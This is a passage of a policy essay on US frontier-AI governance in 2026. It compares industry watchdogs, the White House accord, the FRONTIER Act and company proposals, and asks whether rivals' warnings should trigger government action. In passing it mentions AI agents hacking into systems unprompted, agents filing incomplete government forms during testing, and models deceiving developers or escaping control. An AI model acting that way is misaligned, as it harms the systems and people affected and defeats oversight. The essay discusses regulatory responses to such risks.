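Ball's plan would have several private regulators instead of one. The government would authorize and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join. A regulator would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused its models. The regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball does not claim to know which approach is best and wants to try several to find out. The regulators would oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost every week.

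Thomas describes a version of private governance in which, if one member has a safety lapse, the whole body can lose its government certification and every member its legal protection. Members would then have a strong reason to report a careless rival early. Thomas objects that this pressure weakens when a body has few members. A developer facing criticism might also move to a more lenient body, although Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

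The legal protection would also cover the kind of harm that officials feared from Fable 5, because a hacker who jailbreaks a model is misusing it. A protected developer would therefore have less to lose by ignoring a warning, unless doing so could end its protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes any such exemption. In September 2026 he told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to keep AI companies liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. But without an exemption, developers would have little reason to join.

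### The watchdog plans of July 2026

Industry leaders took up the FINRA model after the Fable 5 shutdown. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a US standards body with federal oversight. Companies would pay most of its costs, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

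At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the US. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the tests could also check for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

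Rivals would have a smaller part in Hassabis's plan than in Thomas's. They would provide money and help design the early tests, but the standards body would carry out the assessments with federal agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write tests that no developer has seen. His plan also focuses on the period before release, whereas Amazon found the jailbreak afterwards. For problems found after release, Hassabis says only that developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities. He does not say who would decide which vulnerabilities were critical, or what would happen if the developer disagreed.

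The administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Although the SEC is a financial regulator, Fortune (2026) notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. It was still unclear which tests the watchdog would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

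Hassabis hoped to launch his body by the end of the year, and his plan won praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that either body was about to open. Bessent had begun to stress other concerns. He warned against regulatory capture by the large AI companies at the September hearing, and in early October he called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Neither remark rules out a watchdog, but the White House had by then chosen a voluntary agreement.

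### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments, which form four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
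2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Under the four layers, each company polices itself with help from an outside auditor, although Trump said outside the White House, "They're really going to be policing each other," Sanger reports. The companies' only agreed role in one another's safety is to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a single testing method or provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

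The accord gives companies no channel for complaints about a rival, no deadline for answering a complaint and no penalty for ignoring one. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the government will later turn the commitments into law. Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of voluntary pledges for the Biden administration in 2023, told Sanger that officials knew at the time that pledges would not be enough.

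The companies have since agreed on some dates for putting their controls in place. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. But a company that received a warning in February would still have no deadline for answering it.

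### Clayton's task force

The administration officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders have taken a tougher tone than the accord. In a message to AI companies, they said they would not tolerate late notification, "inadequate corrective action" or a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Inadequate corrective action could include declining to fix a flagged model, but the message did not specify the penalty.

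One of the force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton has said the force is considering making these reports compulsory. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

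Clayton was talking about companies that report their own incidents. It is not clear whether Michael's system would also accept a report about a competitor or give the competitor a chance to reply.

Government guidance published on 16 October covers even less of the problem. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. The guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A jailbreak like Amazon's would probably fall outside this definition of an incident, because a person was directing the model.

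The task force has 120 days to advise the president on how the government should handle AI. Stan puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, counting from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter; counting from its creation would make it 1 February. At the October meeting, members commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, including a part on "model control and accountability", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

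## The case for a public authority that decides on its own evidence

Supporters of a public authority accept that rivals will sometimes notice a danger first. They would let a warning like Amazon's prompt an investigation, but want a public body with its own testers and legal powers to make the decision. They also want that body to examine powerful models before anyone complains. OpenAI, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, argues that democratic governments should set the rules because companies should not do so alone.

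One argument for a public authority is that it could be given more access than a rival, which usually sees only a competitor's public models, and only from outside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to place independent evaluators inside frontier developers with much the same access as employees. Under his proposal, developers would also have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

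Governments also have resources that companies don't. OpenAI mentions classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A rival may find that a model answers detailed questions about a virus but be unable to tell whether the instructions would work, which government weapons scientists are better placed to judge.

### Why voluntary promises give way

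The other part of the argument is that companies relax their promises under competition. Many developers have published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation organization METR, lists promises to stop releasing or developing a model if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Such a promise costs a company little until it has a dangerous model to sell, when keeping it may become very expensive.

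Some policies therefore had an escape clause. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If Anthropic used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

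There is a reasonable case for these clauses, since holding back a model that helps people build weapons may protect few people if a competitor already sells a similar one. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. A company that shows a rival's safeguards are poor has also found a reason to weaken its own.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". In the third version of its policy, the company recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Amodei now argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan quotes his conclusion: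 "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Anthropic's behaviour is mixed evidence that a public authority is needed. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no law required it to. It also plans to try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Companies will evidently accept some delay even if their rivals don't, but Anthropic has so far volunteered for a much shorter wait than Amodei wants to make mandatory.

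### What the 2026 proposals would let the government do

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader AI law. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo audits twice a year by private organizations certified by CAISI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

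Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft, and its safety rules for the largest developers became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The act's auditors are "independent verification organizations", private bodies that need a government licence and must show that they are independent of the AI industry.

Anthropic has made more than one proposal. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, called for legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. In October, Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation.

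| Proposal | What lets the government act | Who produces the evidence | What the government may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing lets CAISI stop a release | CAISI, which tests the most capable models before release | Nothing binding. CAISI recommends fixes, and the developer publishes the findings and its response |
| FRONTIER Act | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a first order | Licensed private verifiers and the Commerce Department | Suspension or limits on development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days at first and then up to 90 days at a time |
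| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a federal judge to suspend the model |
| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or abilities above set limits without matching safeguards | Government agencies or testers that they license | A block on release, training or internal use, through a defined process |

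Both bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably have fallen far below it, if Anthropic was right that the software flaws were minor and already known.

Anthropic's other defence, that competing models could find the same flaws, would have led to a dispute over the FRONTIER Act's wording. The Act covers help with a cyberweapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that all these companies sell. A government lawyer could use that condition to argue that a developer is not excused just because another company's model is also unsafe.

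Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have imposed controls "until further notice", as his June letter did. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), every order must give its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Act's time limit on orders would have made no difference in this case, since Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days.

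The Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access, might still be able to use export controls.

### Who should have the last word

The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise the Secretary but could not veto an order. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for assessing that kind of danger. If it had not, the Secretary could issue an order based on little testing, and would have to defend the evidence only if the developer challenged the order.

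Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to a judge before shutting down a model. Neither the Commerce Department nor any other agency could suspend one on its own, even if Commerce found an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This would protect a company from an administration that disliked it, which Anthropic has reason to want, but it would also delay an order in the most urgent cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

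Amodei's outline would let the government act earlier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes the test as "unacceptable risk", with no mention of imminence. The outline would also let the government block a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Acting earlier would suit the worst cases better, because a shutdown may come too late once a catastrophe is imminent. But it would also give officials more room to act on weak grounds. Much would depend on who set the limits and how precisely.

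### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought the parts of the original package could be brought together for a floor vote in December. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

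Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want an AI bill but that the White House may not welcome one. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee. The FRONTIER Act would still have a sponsor in the majority, because Trahan is a Democrat.

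It would also compete with other proposals. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a separate draft on catastrophic risks by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, which would go much further than any plan in the table.

### Whether a rival could use the new channels

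The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving competitors a formal channel. It would require the Under Secretary to set up a confidential way for "a frontier developer or member of the public" to report a critical safety incident. Officials would have to review every report from a frontier developer, but could ignore one from a member of the public, such as an academic. Developers would have to report incidents involving their own models, but nothing in the section on the channel stops them from also reporting a rival's, and officials would have to review those reports too.

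The difficulty is that the definition of an incident excludes a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Amazon's report would probably not have qualified. A second channel covers catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm, but only large developers can use it, and only for their own models.

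A rival could still send its finding to the developer's verifier or to the Under Secretary. If the verifier concludes from new information that its last assessment no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplementary report to the government and the developer. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to monitor a significant change in risk. So a rival's warning could prompt a review, as supporters of a public authority want, but the rival would have no right to an answer.

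OpenAI's blueprint includes no procedure for complaints by competitors, only a request for legal certainty that developers may share threat information and safety methods. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such procedure either.

### When the company disputes the finding

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that disagrees with CAISI can still release the model if it publishes CAISI's findings and its own response. Customers and reporters could then judge for themselves, but the developer would always make the final decision on release.

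The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for companies in its top tier. After a routine assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether those steps are enough. By day 30, the developer must send the government a report that includes the verifier's opinion. After a supplementary report, the developer has seven days to reply and must write to the government by day 21.

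The developer could presumably use its reply to argue that the verifier was wrong, but the bill provides no separate way to contest a finding. The closest substitute is the Under Secretary's power to order a new assessment that tries to reproduce the result. The verifier has a reason to report weaknesses in writing. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

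A developer that does not reply faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but the section on verifiers contains no fine for a developer that replies on time and refuses the recommended fix. If the danger is serious but not yet imminent, the developer may be able to refuse and keep selling. A verifier that decides a risk is both catastrophic and imminent must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also suspend a model without waiting for a verifier, but only for a risk of that kind. The bill therefore has few steps between the base and the tip of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early.

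The emergency order at the top of the pyramid can at least be limited to particular users, uses or means of access, or to the period when a certain safeguard is missing. With that power, officials could have limited Fable 5's work on software security until Anthropic had installed its new filter, while letting hospitals and other customers keep using the model for other work.

### Whether the authority could keep up

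The main objection is that such an authority would be understaffed and slow. CAISI has had little money and no secure legal footing. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so even the smallest of them would spend more than 300 times the institute's $10 million in an average year. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and shifted its focus toward standards and innovation. CAISI still had no statute of its own in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Obernolte thought it unhealthy for every new administration to create a new agency.

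OpenAI replies that Congress should build up CAISI before giving it more work. CAISI would get permanent legal status, enough funding, access to classified computers and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay, including researchers on temporary assignments. Testing before release would become compulsory only after that. But if CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the requirement would therefore apply only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. An administration that disliked testing could defeat the requirement by keeping CAISI small.

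The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers do most of the testing. That avoids the limits government pay scales put on hiring, but each developer would choose and retain its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. This seems right while the number stays that small, because the government would need only a few good testing teams and would not also have to license and check private testers.

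Critics doubt that either kind of tester would change much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing but notes that the major developers already test their models and sees no guarantee that the results would have consequences. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the June shutdown, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb costs that small ones cannot. His objection is weaker against rules that exempt smaller developers. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

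Thresholds can also leave out dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would count later training as well as the first run, which partly addresses the problem Ball raised about reasoning models. But Anthropic expects the computing power needed for dangerous abilities to fall over time, and the Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

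Putting the verifiers in place would also take time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the Act became law to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier. Even if the next Congress passed the bill in its first weeks, those developers might not need a verifier until the second half of 2028.

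## The case against letting rivals set government action in motion

Supporters of an industry body and supporters of a public authority both assume that competitors' warnings will do more good than harm. Sceptics doubt this, and would leave most dangers to courts, customers and ordinary law. Most of them were arguing against licensing plans or the order against Fable 5, and few have written about complaint channels specifically, but much of their reasoning applies to those channels too.

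### How a complaint can pay

A company can get ahead of a competitor without improving its own product by making the competitor's business slower or more expensive. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A complaint to a regulator can do this even if the complaint is entirely true.

Suppose developer A earns $100 million a week from a new model. Its rival B spends $1 million on a complaint that B thinks has a one in ten chance of success. If the complaint succeeds, the government suspends A's model for two weeks, and a quarter of the lost business, worth $50 million, moves to B. B's expected gain is a tenth of that, or $5 million, which is five times what it spent. A's expected loss is $20 million, plus the cost of defending itself, which it pays even if the complaint fails.

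The government could fine B $5 million for a failed complaint. B would then expect to pay $4.5 million in fines, more than the $4 million it would otherwise make, so it would probably not complain. But the same fine would deter an honest company with an even chance of being right and no customers to gain. Fining only complaints made in bad faith would avoid this, but bad faith is hard to prove.

Delay is especially costly in AI. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, which is about a fifth of that period if it lasts three months.

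Alberto (2026), in *Kayfable*, thought Anthropic could reasonably have refused the government's June demand to avoid setting a precedent for shutting down a product over "a competitor's panic call". Anthropic argued instead that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's investment in Anthropic also made its position very different from B's.

Established companies could turn a complaint channel into a barrier to entry by using it against every promising newcomer. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has voiced a related concern about regulation. In a speech published as the FTC's *Seoul International Competition Forum Remarks* (2025), he cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Ferguson applied similar reasoning to AI in September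 2026, after Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not mention complaints by rivals.

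Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many of their safety concerns are genuine. He also thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little protection from cheaper competitors. Some of those competitors are Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The article cites an Axios report that in July OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about powerful models of this kind.

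Those warnings serve the two companies' commercial interests, which is a good reason to check them, but they also have some substance. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, notes in the same article that people already strip the refusals out of open-weight models and share the modified versions.

Fear of retaliation might reduce complaints. If B complains about A this month, A can complain about B's next model, and with so few frontier developers, each would expect to deal with the others again. But this deterrent could be so strong that the large companies leave one another alone and complain only about outsiders, which is close to what von Thun fears.

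### Who can afford to answer

To answer a complaint, a developer needs engineers to reproduce the finding, lawyers to write the reply and perhaps weeks of work on a fix. The cost depends more on the complaint than on the size of the company. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. If a response cost $5 million, that would be about forty minutes of revenue for Anthropic at that rate, but three months of revenue for a start-up making $20 million a year.

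David Sacks has made the same argument about safety rules in general, objecting that large companies can absorb costs that small ones cannot. He raised this objection on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), while attacking the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. That threshold, 10^25 computing operations, is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but said that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

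A complaint made after release could also demand something that an open-weight developer is unable to do. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 or switch it off because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A company that has published its model's weights can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. That may be a reason to examine such models more carefully before release.

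Small companies also lack connections. Geomblog's *The "fable" of Anthropic and the USG* (2026) asks why Amazon delivered its warning through what amounted to a call to a "buddy" at the White House. A start-up founder probably could not have made that call, or sent senior staff to Washington the same weekend to contest the warning. A formal channel with published rules might therefore be fairer to small companies than having none.

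Amodei replies to Sacks that Anthropic's proposals usually exempt smaller developers. Kahn adds that big restaurant chains also find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. This comparison is reassuring about ordinary safety rules, but less so about letting rivals set government action in motion, because restaurants usually cannot start investigations of one another.

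Exempting small developers from complaints would leave nobody to act on a warning about a small company's dangerous model. A public authority could instead reduce the burden by reproducing the finding at its own expense before asking the developer for anything.

### Sacks and the Fable 5 order

Sacks nevertheless defended the June order, which rested on another company's report. He argued that Anthropic had to fix any vulnerability, "big or small", because it had itself described Mythos as a cyberweapon. thezvi responds to this defence line by line in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, arguing that no useful model is free of vulnerabilities and that Sacks usually puts commerce ahead of caution "except when it hurts Anthropic".

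The two positions are partly compatible, because someone can oppose routine inspections and still want the government to respond to an emergency. Sacks objects to a permanent agency that would make developers queue for approval of their models, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. A single emergency order against one of the world's richest developers puts no compliance costs on start-ups, and officials believed that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level.

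But Sacks's "big or small" standard is hard to reconcile with his worry about costs, since applying it to everyone would ruin a small developer. The order also led towards the kind of approval process he opposes, because officials then expected any future model at Mythos's level to go through them before release. And if a trusted partner's report was enough to justify the order, Sacks objects to who pays for the system that handles rivals' warnings, not to such warnings in general.

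Adam Thierer, another opponent of heavy AI regulation, was more consistent. He thought Anthropic had invited controls on itself for years, but he still called the order "truly outrageous" and part of a wider move towards political control of AI.

### Why companies might share less

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, raised a different objection within days of the shutdown. He warned, according to Nolan, that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Ball could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security, but called the order "cartoonish" either way.

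Ball illustrated the problem with a parable in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. In a country that does not regulate medicines, a drug company warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and it limits who can have it. It later releases the drug more widely, and a few patients end up in hospital. The company replies that side effects on this scale are normal and that the benefits far outweigh them. The government, which has heard the company talk about safety for years, bans the drug indefinitely. It never makes clear whether it wants a fix for this side effect, a fix for all side effects or an apology.

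Anthropic had been unusually frank about the dangers of Mythos and the limits of Fable 5's safeguards. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in the document it published with the model that the UK's AI Security Institute had achieved a substantial jailbreak and was making progress towards a universal one. Sacks then used the company's warnings as evidence against it. A developer watching this could conclude that it is safer to play down a model's abilities and keep bad test results private. thezvi quotes one analyst who suggested, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI should make its next model look weaker than it was.

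The evidence since then is mixed. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). That may have nothing to do with the June order on Fable 5, since the order came from Washington. But one of Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI, was still willing to publish alarming news about its own model two months after the order. In August it disclosed that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework, and said it had paused some training for two weeks.

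After the order, Anthropic promised the government more access and faster reports. The threat of punishment may lead companies to hand over more when officials ask, but also to look for less or volunteer less. That loss would be hard to measure, because nobody outside a company can count the tests it decided not to run.

Officials could limit the damage by punishing developers only for refusing to fix a flaw, not for having one. Even then, developers would need to know in advance which flaws they had to fix. Ball complained in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model as capable as Mythos.

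### Ball's licensed auditors

Ball supports some oversight. In *What Should Be Done*, he calls the government's fears about frontier AI serious and legitimate. The essay develops his earlier plan for private regulators, starting from the safety frameworks that the companies write for themselves. California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to publish these frameworks, and Ball would have federal law require it too.

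Government-licensed private auditors would then check whether each developer was following its own framework and examine how it used its models to build better ones. Separate auditors could cover cyberattacks, biological risks and internal governance. As well as offering the protection from lawsuits in Ball's earlier plan, the government could make certification compulsory or buy only from certified companies. Ball expects that uncertified developers would in any case lose large customers and struggle to find insurance.

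This plan gives competitors no special role. An auditor already working inside the developer could check a rival's claim against internal records and the full set of safeguards. The developer would be showing its flaws to someone whose job was to check its procedures, and it would have less reason to fear a sudden shutdown.

Ball acknowledges that a company with a lax framework could follow it perfectly and pass. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write a really good safety standard and that the leading developers are best placed to try. Over time, the auditors might learn enough to write common standards. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he published the proposal, which he said was his own.

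### Relying on existing law

Other sceptics oppose any new body because they think consumer protection, product liability and criminal law already give AI companies enough reason to be careful.

Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud committed with it, but should not become an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The FTC could pursue a company that advertised as unbreakable safeguards it knew were weak. It would have had little basis for such a case over Fable 5, because Anthropic had said openly that its safeguards were imperfect.

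Sacks puts more weight on product liability. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He added that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) connects this to the burden on small companies, arguing that an audit costs a start-up roughly what it costs a giant, while liability grows with what a product does.

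The European Union will strengthen this kind of liability on 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

Under this approach, if a developer ignored a rival's warning and the predicted harm followed, the victims' lawyers could still use the warning to show that the company had known of the danger. The developer would then have to take a sound warning seriously, without any official deciding in advance who was right. But lawsuits, like government orders, can leave a company worse off for knowing about a flaw. A company worried about being sued might tell its staff not to write flaws down, so Murphy's objection applies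 to liability too.

flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* describes the traditional American approach as prosecuting the person who misuses a tool, in this case an AI model, and leaving the tool alone. Prosecution works less well when the attacker is anonymous or abroad. It may not work at all when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

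### Harm that nobody can pay for

The main reply to the sceptics is that all these laws act mostly after someone has been hurt. The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur* suggests that the FTC's chairman is comfortable with that. Acting afterwards is often good enough for fraud or a faulty product, because courts can compensate the victims and the next company learns from the case. It works less well for an epidemic, because compensation is little use to people who have died.

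The prospect of paying damages should also make companies careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain if the developer spent $100 million to remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. On purely financial grounds, it would not spend $100 million to remove the risk.

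Small companies, which sceptics most want to protect from regulation, would be the least able to pay damages. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay far more, but much of their value depends on investors' expectations and would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker. A developer could answer that several competing models would have done the same, as Anthropic said about Fable 5.

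Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has to judge the risk before any harm occurs and can charge a careless developer more. But insurers would need to cap their coverage, and someone else would have to bear the losses above the cap.

The government may step in even without AI legislation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a legal framework, officials will improvise with export controls and supply chain rules, as they did against Anthropic.

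## How far a competitor's warning can be trusted

Officials must first decide how much to believe a company that reports its competitor, whether they are improvising or following a statute. Supporters of an industry body, supporters of a public authority and sceptics disagree about this, largely because they make different assumptions about how often rivals warn about dangerous models and how often about harmless ones.

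### What one warning adds

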